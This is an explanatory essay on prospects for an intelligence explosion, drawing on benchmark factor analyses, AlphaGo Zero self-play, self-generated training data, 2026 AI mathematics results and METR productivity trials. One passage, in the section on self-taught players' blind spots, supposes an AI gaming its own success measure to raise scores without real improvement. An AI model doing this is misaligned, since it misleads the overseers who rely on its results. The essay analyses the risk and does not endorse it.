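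Greenblatt estimated that in early April, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic were working about 1.6 times faster, but overall AI progress was only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. The overall speedup is smaller because engineering is only part of the labor in AI research, labor is only one input to better algorithms, and algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of progress. If Anthropic's figure of 40 is a score on a loosely worded survey, the company and Greenblatt may disagree less than they seem to. He has asked Anthropic to explain what employees were estimating and to publish the model behind its conversion.

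## Tests of whether intelligence is one capacity or many skills

AI tools can make engineers several times faster while speeding up research much less, partly because they do some research tasks much better than others. If a single capacity underlies all the skills involved, these gaps should close as models improve, without separate work on each skill. An AI that improved that capacity would get better at programming, choosing experiments and improving itself all at once. If the skills are separate, each may need its own training data and engineering effort, and a breakthrough in one could leave the others unchanged.

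### One scale for all minds

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both later senior researchers at Google DeepMind, proposed a definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that would give every possible agent a single score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the agent's expected total reward there. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and the sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. Simpler environments count for more, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another counts about a thousandth as much.

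Nobody can calculate this score exactly, and Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes a practical test hard to build. The weights are also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects weighting those environments by simplicity.

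A single score also doesn't imply a single capacity. A decathlon total combines different skills, such as running and pole vaulting, and a different points table might produce a different champion. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a similar objection to ranking minds by a single number. They understand general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and see no non-arbitrary way to weight those goals and environments. They add that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless there is a single scale for it to grow along.

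This is a serious problem for Bostrom's equations, which treat intelligence as a quantity that doubles. It matters less for the economic models of the feedback loop, because most of them track how much computation a fixed task takes, and engineers can measure that without defining intelligence.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, argued in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the same year.

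Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. In his view, human intelligence is suited to the problem of being human, just as an octopus's intelligence is suited to being an octopus.

Yudkowsky replied that most of the possible problems covered by the theorem have no pattern to learn, whereas the real world is full of patterns. He compared programs that predict the flips of a coin that may be biased. One always gives heads a 73 percent chance, which is ideal for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. Another uses Laplace's rule, which gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. Within a couple of hundred flips, it does almost as well on the 73 percent coin, and it can also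 learn that a different coin lands heads only 7 percent of the time. But it would never detect that heads and tails were strictly alternating, as a person would. Some learners are therefore more general than others, even though none is universal, and an AI could be more general than a person.

Yudkowsky is right about the theorem. If it ruled out an AI more general than people, it would also rule out people being more general than octopuses. But his example shows only that some learners are more general than others, not that improving one of a learner's skills will improve the others.

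Chollet's better argument was that raising an individual's cognitive ability does little for what that individual can achieve unless the surrounding tools and institutions improve too. Human brains have changed little in 20,000 years, yet people can now do far more because they have accumulated tools, knowledge and institutions. Chollet wrote that a smart human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape", and that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional control over the world. He thought civilization as a whole would eventually build superhuman AI, but that no such AI could build something greater than itself, just as no individual person can.

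Yudkowsky answered that we can learn little about the limits of intelligence from human geniuses, because all people have nearly the same brain design. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that isn't evidence about whether people can. He also denied that a large group always outperforms an individual. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of players who were led by four chess masters and coordinated their moves on an online forum.

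Chollet's point about tools is weaker for AI research than for most activities. An AI working inside a company can use its code, its chips and the scientific literature from the first day, so it doesn't have to recreate them. But it can't make all those tools work as fast as it thinks. Yudkowsky accepted this to some extent, suggesting that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster. Chollet says in AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet* that self-improvement is real, but that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Both men expect bottlenecks and disagree largely about how severe they would be.

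### How psychologists find a general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between human cognitive tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

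Factor analysis and a close relative, principal component analysis, summarize such patterns. In principal component analysis, a researcher puts all the tests on the same scale, calculates the correlation between each pair, and finds the weighted combination of tests that accounts for the most variation between test-takers. This combination is the first component. The next component accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. Factor analysis works similarly, but considers only the variation that tests have in common.

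If K tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component's share of the variation is

(1 + (K − 1)r)/K

With twelve tests and an average correlation of 0.475, the first component accounts for 52 percent of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives a typical range of 40 to 60 percent for people. A large first component mainly reflects a high average correlation and doesn't explain why the correlation is high.

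Psychologists still disagree about why scores on different mental tests are correlated. Some think that people differ in a single underlying resource, such as how efficiently their neurons work. Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that each test draws on many small abilities, and that scores are correlated because different tests share some of them. A more recent theory is that abilities help one another to develop.

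Each theory implies something different for a machine that improves itself. If intelligence is a single resource, one improvement would help everywhere. If Thomson was right, improving one small ability would help only with the tasks that use it. If abilities support one another, gains would spread, but perhaps only after further training. Under all three theories, test scores would correlate positively and have a large first component.

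### The general factor in language models

Researchers have applied the same methods to AI by treating each language model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu 2026) used a July 2026 leaderboard with twelve benchmarks, four of them meant to resemble paid professional work or the use of software tools. The main sample contained 96 model configurations, some of which were the same model with different settings. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. Putting that into the formula gives a first component that explains about 81 percent of the variance, close to the 79.4 percent Zhu found.

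Other studies also point to a large first dimension. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found one on tests in Danish, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) concluded that many standard benchmarks measure the same thing. The shares below aren't strictly comparable because some studies used factor analysis and others principal components.

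| Study | Test-takers and tests | Share of variation on the first dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Human studies, as summarized by Krakauer | People taking varied cognitive tests | 40–60% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | About 66% |
| *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* | Language models, 8 tests in Danish | 75% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
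| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |

These shares are higher than those for people, but they don't show that a language model's abilities are more unified than a person's. In a mixed group of five-year-olds and adults, vocabulary, arithmetic and even height would be strongly correlated, because all three increase with age. A sample of language models similarly mixes small, old models with large, recent ones.

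Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor among models appears to be a proxy for their size, a complication that human studies don't have. Zhu reports that when Kearns removed the effect of scale, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, about the same as in people.

Release dates account for about half of the variation in the general factor in Zhu's data. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, although the uncertainty range for the drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points. Krakauer made a similar adjustment, and the first component fell from 90 to 77 percent.

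A substantial general factor remains after these adjustments, but it could have causes other than a single faculty. Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that companies optimize them for well-known benchmarks. Interconnects says that companies treat popular benchmarks as training goals, and that researchers usually solve a domain by concentrating on it, with only occasional and messy generalization. If a rich company pays for better data in mathematics, programming and medicine at the same time, its models' scores will rise together even if improving one skill does nothing for the others.

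However, proponents only need some change that improves many skills together, even if intelligence isn't a single faculty. Scale seems to be one such change. If using more compute raises most scores, a more efficient training algorithm might too. Larger models, though, have usually also been trained on more and better data. In a smaller sample, Zhu adjusted for training compute as well as release date, and this weakened the general factor no more than adjusting for release date alone. But newer models also tend to be larger, so the effects of size and release date are hard to separate.

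A better test would be to train one model on one skill and measure how its other skills change. Comparing finished models can't isolate this effect, because companies change the data, size and training method together.

### What the other dimensions contain

If models differed only in general ability, the components after the first would be noise. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), the second component emphasizes mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three substantial factors in an earlier group of models, with no single one dominant. They roughly correspond to comprehension, predicting text and reasoning.

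The number of factors also depends on the rule researchers use to decide which to keep. Zhu compared each component with what random data of the same size would produce, and only the first passed. Another team, which Zhu cites, used a different rule and found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

Krakauer's second component, which accounts for about 7 percent of the variation, separates competition mathematics and graduate-level science from school arithmetic and short programming tasks. After he removed the general factor, most of the correlations between benchmarks became negative, averaging −0.24. He interprets this as specialization hidden beneath the general factor, but the method itself produces much of the negative correlation. The general factor weights the five benchmarks nearly equally, so removing it leaves each model with five scores that add up to about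 zero. The average correlation will then be close to −0.25 whatever the models' abilities, so the grouping of benchmarks is more informative than the negative average.

Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is weakening as companies build models that specialize in reasoning. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 percent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 percent among four models released from September 2024 onward. With so few models in the later group, the drop could easily be due to which ones he happened to include. Zhu's much larger sample from July 2026 still has a dominant general factor, though on different tests.

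Zhu also tested whether the smaller dimensions improve predictions. The average of a model's other scores accounted for 77 percent of the variation in scores on a held-out benchmark of professional work or tool use. Using three factors instead raised this to 81 percent, but the advantage disappeared with another family of statistical methods. The general score contains most of the information about which models do better, and the rest is small and hard to measure reliably.

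### Uneven ability within one model

A model can be much better at some tasks than others even when there is a strong general factor. Before looking for factors, researchers rescale each benchmark so that the average model scores zero, which discards any information about how models compare with people. If every model in the sample were superhuman at arithmetic and very bad at planning a research project, scores on the two would still be highly correlated as long as the models that were better at one were also better at the other.

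Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this kind of profile "strange intelligence". They expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within a single subject, and to make mistakes that few people would make. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, for example, but those tests indicate broader ability only in humans, if at all. By the same argument, skeptics can't conclude from a silly mistake that a system lacks general intelligence, because people have blind spots too. They can't hold a hundred digits of pi in their heads while calculating them, or sense electrical fields in water.

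Evidence from 2026 shows that models' abilities in AI research are uneven. METR credited models with speeding up Anthropic's work, but those models still needed people at the most important stages of training. Open-weight models also lag further behind the leading models in cyber capabilities than they do overall. If one capacity determined every score, the lag would be about the same in every area.

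These gaps might close as general ability rises, or companies might have to close them one by one. The correlations are consistent with both. The gaps also matter more to an intelligence explosion than the size of the first component, because the part of research that AI does worst sets the pace of the whole.

### Whether skill at AI research is enough

Many proponents argue that an AI only needs to be better than people at AI research to start an intelligence explosion, even if it is bad at law or cooking. On this view, whether intelligence is one capacity determines how far the explosion spreads, but not whether it begins.

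The commenter who defended *AI 2027* under the Interconnects post takes this position and suggests ways to train AI directly for the messy parts of research. A company could reward a model when its idea improves a small training run, or have it practice forecasting experimental results. The commenter thinks people would need perhaps 3 to 10 years to get from automated engineering to fully automated research without AI help or extra chips. As a precedent, the commenter cites the roughly ten years between AlexNet and GPT-4, but acknowledges that growth in compute drove much of that progress.

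Interconnects expresses doubt that success at coding will carry over to scientific judgment, and says that training on coding could just as easily narrow a model's abilities. The systems that have surpassed people by the widest margins, such as the Go program AlphaGo, learned in environments that consisted only of the game. AI research is not confined in this way, and there is no simple way to check most of its results.

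Proponents are right that an AI doesn't have to be good at everything to start an intelligence explosion, but AI research itself takes many skills, including writing code, noticing strange data, choosing experiments and judging a model's answers. Judging answers can involve almost any subject. A researcher who wants a model to give better medical advice, for example, needs some way to tell good advice from bad. So the question of one capacity or many skills also applies within AI research, and the answer affects whether an explosion starts. If the skills are separate, those with slow feedback, such as choosing a research direction that shows results only after a year, could hold up the rest.

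If intelligence is many separate skills, that would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. Training an AI in everything a research team does is a much smaller job than training it in all human work, and companies have a strong incentive to do it. But nobody knows whether the training methods the commenter suggests would produce good judgment at the scale of a leading model.

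How far the explosion would spread is less certain. If intelligence is one capacity, an AI that far surpassed people at research would already be good at most other intellectual work. If it isn't, the AI would have to build the missing skills. The commenter expects superhuman AI researchers to work out how, even where it would have taken people a long time. For many skills, though, they would first need data from hospitals, workshops or negotiations, and faster thinking wouldn't make that data arrive sooner. They could reduce the delay by inventing methods that learn from far fewer examples. If a machine could learn a new trade from as little practice as a person needs, the separateness of skills would matter much less.

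## Experiments on learning without human data

An AI system that generated its own training data wouldn't have to wait for places such as hospitals or workshops to supply it. Board game programs have done this since 2017, starting with only the rules and surpassing every human player within days. The approach has since spread to computer code and mathematics, where a computer can also check the answers. Some proponents expect it to spread to AI research next, while skeptics doubt that anyone can check research ideas as easily.

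### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used a neural network that takes a Go position and produces a probability p for each possible move and a value v, between −1 and 1, that estimates which player will win. The network started with random weights, so both outputs were useless at first.

The program improves on the network's moves by searching. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, each following one line of play. The rules determine which position follows each move, so the program can look ahead without error. At each step of a simulation, it picks the move with the highest sum of two terms: the average value the search has found after that move, and a bonus that is larger for moves with a high p and smaller for moves the search has already tried often. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the result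 to the averages for all the moves that led there. The share of simulations that chose each move, π, is usually a better guide than p, and the program uses it to decide what to play.

The game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where the sum runs over the possible moves a. (DeepMind also added a small penalty on large weights.) The first term pulls v toward the actual result. The second pulls p toward π, so the network learns to suggest at a glance what had taken 1,600 simulations to find. A search that starts from the improved network finds better moves still, and the cycle repeats.

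*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) reports that after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, a self-taught program won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, a larger network beat DeepMind's strongest earlier version 89–11. Much of this strength still came from search. On the Elo scale used to rate players, the finished network scored 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, a gap at which the weaker side should win about one game in 200,000. The team also trained a network on the games of human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

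AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in full in 2018, applied nearly the same procedure to chess and the Japanese game shogi. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites those four hours to show how much practice a simulated environment makes possible. DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 of Google's AI chips at once, so the same practice would have taken a single chip more than two years.

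Self-play improved the player but not the training procedure, which people wrote and which didn't change. So it isn't an example of the loop that Good described. It does show how quickly a fixed procedure can take a system past human level when a computer can simulate the whole problem exactly and score every attempt with very little computation.

### Opposite lessons from the same program

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took the result as evidence for his side of the 2008 argument. The program played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, and its design was simpler than its predecessor's. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human. No program had redesigned itself during that time, so he argued that very fast gains didn't require self-improvement. Yudkowsky admitted that he would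 have lost money betting against such fast progress.

Hanson thought AlphaGo Zero was one more useful tool, like the simple methods that already beat people at sorting a list or fitting a line to data. Software that does many jobs combines such tools in complicated ways, and he expected most of the work to be in combining them. In a separate reply on Overcoming Bias, he argued that a single innovation rarely brings a big jump and that most of the value comes from many small innovations.

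Yudkowsky also guessed that skeptics might fall back on the argument that the world outside Go is full of facts that took people centuries to gather and are very hard to learn, however fast a machine thinks. He wanted them to write this assumption down and watch for evidence against it. The breadth of language models doesn't test the assumption, because these models learned from text in which people had already recorded many of those facts.

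### Blind spots in self-taught players

Self-play also left gaps that nobody had noticed. KataGo is a Go program that learned much as AlphaZero did. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, even though human amateurs could beat it. The program led KataGo to build a ring of connected stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo failed to recognize the danger in time. One of the researchers learned the method and used it to beat strong Go programs himself.

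The flaw was hard to repair. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses, including training against such attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

A program that trains by playing against itself learns about the positions that it and its copies tend to reach. An AI that set its own research problems might have similar gaps in what it learns, and its own tests wouldn't reveal them. This doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, since KataGo still beats nearly everyone who doesn't know the trick for defeating it. But an AI that searches hard for high scores could exploit a flaw in its own measure of success, as an attacker exploits a flaw in KataGo, and find methods that raise its score without making better models.

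### Language models that set their own tasks

Outside games, the closest equivalent to a game's rules is a computer that runs code or checks proofs. DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. The system tried to prove a huge number of formal statements and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. In 2024 it solved three of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, though people first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some took the system up to three days.

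*Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025) trained one language model to both write problems and solve them. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Each problem consisted of a short program, an input and an output. The model was shown two of the three and had to work out the third, and a computer ran the code to check its answer. To keep the problems hard but solvable, the model got no reward for writing one that it always or never solved. Otherwise the reward was 1 minus its success rate, so writing a problem that it solved a quarter of the time got a reward of 0.75.

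Starting from a single trivial program, a coding model with 7 billion parameters gained about 10 points on average across published tests of programming and mathematics. It gained about 15 points in mathematics, although it had practiced only on code. This is some evidence that skills learned from checkable tasks spread to related ones. Larger models gained more. But the "zero" in the title refers only to this last stage of training, because the model had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

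*R-Zero* (Huang et al., 2025) tested a similar scheme without a computer to check the answers. It treated the model's most common answer to each problem as the correct one. Scores still rose, but as the problems got harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were right fell from 79 to 63 percent, so the model trained on more of its own mistakes.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

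Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when given one attempt at each problem, but worse when given dozens or hundreds.

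Repeated attempts can reveal abilities that a single attempt would rarely show. A model with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has a 92 percent chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 independent attempts, since 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.92. Training that raises the success rate from 1 to 80 percent makes the model far more useful, but the model could already find the solution before training. Yue and colleagues also found that training had made the models explore less, so they lost some solutions that the untrained versions could find.

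*ProRL*, by Liu and colleagues (2025), reports more optimistic results from training a small model for longer on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts it was given. The earlier result may therefore be due more to short training runs than to reinforcement learning in general.

The distinction matters less to an intelligence explosion than how often a model produces the right attempt. AlphaGo Zero's random network could in principle have played a brilliant game by chance, but it needed millions of games of practice to do so reliably. If a model finds a good idea once in a million attempts, training can reinforce it when each check costs a fraction of a cent, but not when each check requires training another model, because a million training runs would be impractical.

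Training on a model's own output without any check is much less promising. *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) showed that rare material disappears first and that the text eventually turns into nonsense. To see why, suppose each generation is a bell curve fitted to 100 random samples from the previous one. On average the variance shrinks by 1 percent each time, so about 63 percent of it is gone after 100 generations.

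Model collapse happens because each generation's data replaces the last. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. In the linear model they analyzed, error after ten generations is ten times the starting level if new data replaces old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times that level if the data accumulates. Keeping human data prevents collapse, but a model needs information from another source to improve. In mathematics and coding, according to *Transformer*, companies can have AI generate many problems and train new models on the answers that pass a check.

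### Mathematics in 2026

FrontierMath is a collection of problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, with answers a computer can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The later score is on a corrected set, because Epoch AI had found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The errors can't explain most of the rise, because even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored 58 percent.

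Benchmark problems have known answers, but on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on questions it described as open. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Nearly every result came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

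Three hours is low, but the figure leaves out the failures. If each family answers one problem, and the other attempts took as many hours as the successful ones, the total is about 32 hours per success. The software developer Willison (2026) had raised the same issue about ten earlier results, noting that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had tried without success.

OpenAI had a formal proof of every argument for those ten results, which it published as *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) notes that it had formal proofs for only about 42 percent of the main results in the October release. A day after that release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one invalidated a construction in the other two, and revised fourteen more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar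 tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant, and only one formally verified.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results that Lean hasn't checked, which are the majority. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), other mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI thought of some of the questions, which are very specific or go against what experts believed. They suspect that the model chose these questions itself. If they are right, the model posed some of its own questions, as *Absolute Zero* did, but nobody knew the answers to them. OpenAI didn't respond when *Scientific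 American* asked.

People still have to confirm that a formal proof proves the right thing. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about equations that describe moving fluids. A large group of AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, and translating it into Lean and verifying it took another 17. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then discovered that the Lean code didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, calls it "apparently" solved.

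How much these systems relied on people's work is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. Either way, the models learned from the mathematical literature before they went beyond it. So mathematics is a weaker example than Go of learning without human data, but a much better example of a broadly trained system surpassing the people it learned from. This assessment would change only if reviewers rejected a very large share of the manuscripts.

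### Patel's analogy with AI research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once suspected that AI would need "mind-stretching amounts" of recorded expert work in every field. Seeing AI's progress in mathematics helped change his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

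Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that AI has become good at proofs but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. He thinks this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians prove things largely to understand them, whereas an AI company mainly wants methods that make training more efficient or models smarter, and can use one without knowing why it works. Working through thousands of ideas would therefore be more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

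He also thinks a persistent and widely read system would find many ideas that people have missed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, but the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented it two years earlier. That may be true, but it's much easier to see which existing ideas belong together after somebody has combined them.

Cindy Wu objects that Patel skips the hardest part, turning vague goals into measures that a model can improve on without cheating. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good measures already exist. Researchers can check a model's loss on text held out of its training, see how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or test whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that good learning methods tend to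 be general. The transformer's inventors, for example, wanted better translation, and it now generates images too.

Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, also compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can work on without being experts in other subjects. This supports Patel's claim that AI research can improve models broadly without specialists from every field. But loss is a less reliable measure of progress when researchers change the training text, because which model has the lowest loss then depends on the test text. A model trained mostly on encyclopedias will do well on unseen encyclopedia articles, whether or not it gives better advice.

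Checking an idea in AI research can also take far more computing power than checking a proof. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips for experiments. If a small test takes eight chips for an hour, the company can run 300,000 tests a day. That is fewer than the roughly 1.6 million games a day that AlphaGo Zero played, but still plenty for a machine to learn from. If a test takes a tenth of the chips for a month, the company can run only 120 a year. At that rate, the AI can't learn what to try from millions of failures, so it needs good judgment already. Patel's analogy is therefore convincing for small tests, but for large tests it depends on how well small tests predict their results.

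The history of astronomy shows the risk of relying on any measure to judge new ideas. Patel points out in *Terence Tao* that Copernicus put the sun at the center of the planets' orbits, but his circular orbits predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the old earth-centered system. Anyone choosing by accuracy alone would have rejected the better theory. A new approach to AI could also look worse than the existing one at first, and a system that kept only what scored well would drop it.

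In a passage quoted by Noahpinion, Patel expects automated engineers to make up for scarce data by building tens of thousands of times more training environments than exist now. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds such environments for leading AI developers, told Transformer that human expertise is already the bottleneck. To train models to resist malicious instructions, for instance, his company needs people who are very good at attacking them, and few are available to hire. He warns that going too fast will "just produce slop". He is describing today's methods and says this could change, but an engineer can't learn what a good answer looks like in someone else's field just by programming faster.

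Davidson expects AI to get around this by developing a learning method that needs far fewer examples. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, so such efficiency is possible. A small amount of human data might then be enough to confirm that a method developed on digital tasks works elsewhere. Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, replies that efficient learning can't help where the data doesn't exist, as with research skills that people have never written down. He thinks collecting this knowledge and learning to train on it would lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years.

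## Controlled tests of AI systems on AI research

Researchers can test directly whether AI has picked up the skills that nobody wrote down. They give it research work and compare its results with people's or with a preset score. So far AI has done best when a computer could score every attempt, and worst when the AI had to decide what was worth trying.

### Developers with and without AI

One kind of test measures whether people finish their work sooner with AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at METR with 16 programmers who contributed regularly to large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs. The tasks took about two hours on average, and a random draw decided whether the programmers could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed,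 most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Some earlier trials counted lines of code or finished tasks, which can rise with AI even if people get no more done. Becker and colleagues avoided this by having programmers define each task before a random draw decided whether they could use AI on it, and then measuring how long the task took. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent.

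They had an average of five years' experience with their projects, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent 9 percent of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The result is therefore weak evidence about newcomers or small projects, and it concerns software work rather than research. The gap between what people believed and what happened has mattered more since, and METR cited it as one reason to give little weight to a survey of Anthropic's staff.

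METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The table shows the results of both trials. A minus sign means tasks took less time with AI.

| Forecast or measurement | Change in time with AI | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% | |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | |
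| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured, second trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured, second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both ranges from the second trial include zero effect, but METR thinks the trial probably understates how much AI helped. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose ten tasks would take equally long without AI, and AI saves 10 percent of the time on seven of them and 80 percent on the other three. The true saving is 31 percent, but if a programmer holds back those three, the trial finds only 10 percent.

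METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so people gave up less money by refusing. People who worked on something else while an AI agent was busy found it hard to report how long a task had taken. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement. This kind of trial gets harder to run as AI becomes more useful. METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials and assigning each person to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, though assigning people this way would put off even more of AI's keenest users.

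### Tasks with a fixed score

Another approach is to have AI agents do the work alone. An early example, METR's RE-Bench (first published in 2024), compared agents with human experts on seven machine learning engineering problems under time limits and scored the results automatically. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many later tests with automatic scoring. Agents have beaten human experts in several, including one on training a small language model as fast as possible.

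Anthropic runs a test like this whenever it releases a model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

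A 52-fold gain means the original code ran at less than 2 percent of its achievable speed. Code that engineers have already tuned has much less room for improvement, and Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a speed-up of real training. The human figure also covers only one working day, so it doesn't show what a person could do in a month. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code. It shows that models have very quickly become better at improving a program toward a goal that someone else has set.

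*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 75 requests that researchers had made to earlier agents during their own projects. It restores each project's files to their state at the time of the request, including outdated drafts and failed attempts, and checks the new agents' work against about 16 yes-or-no requirements per task. The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, met every requirement on 66.2 percent of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 56.9 percent, and five other models each did so on fewer than 40 percent.

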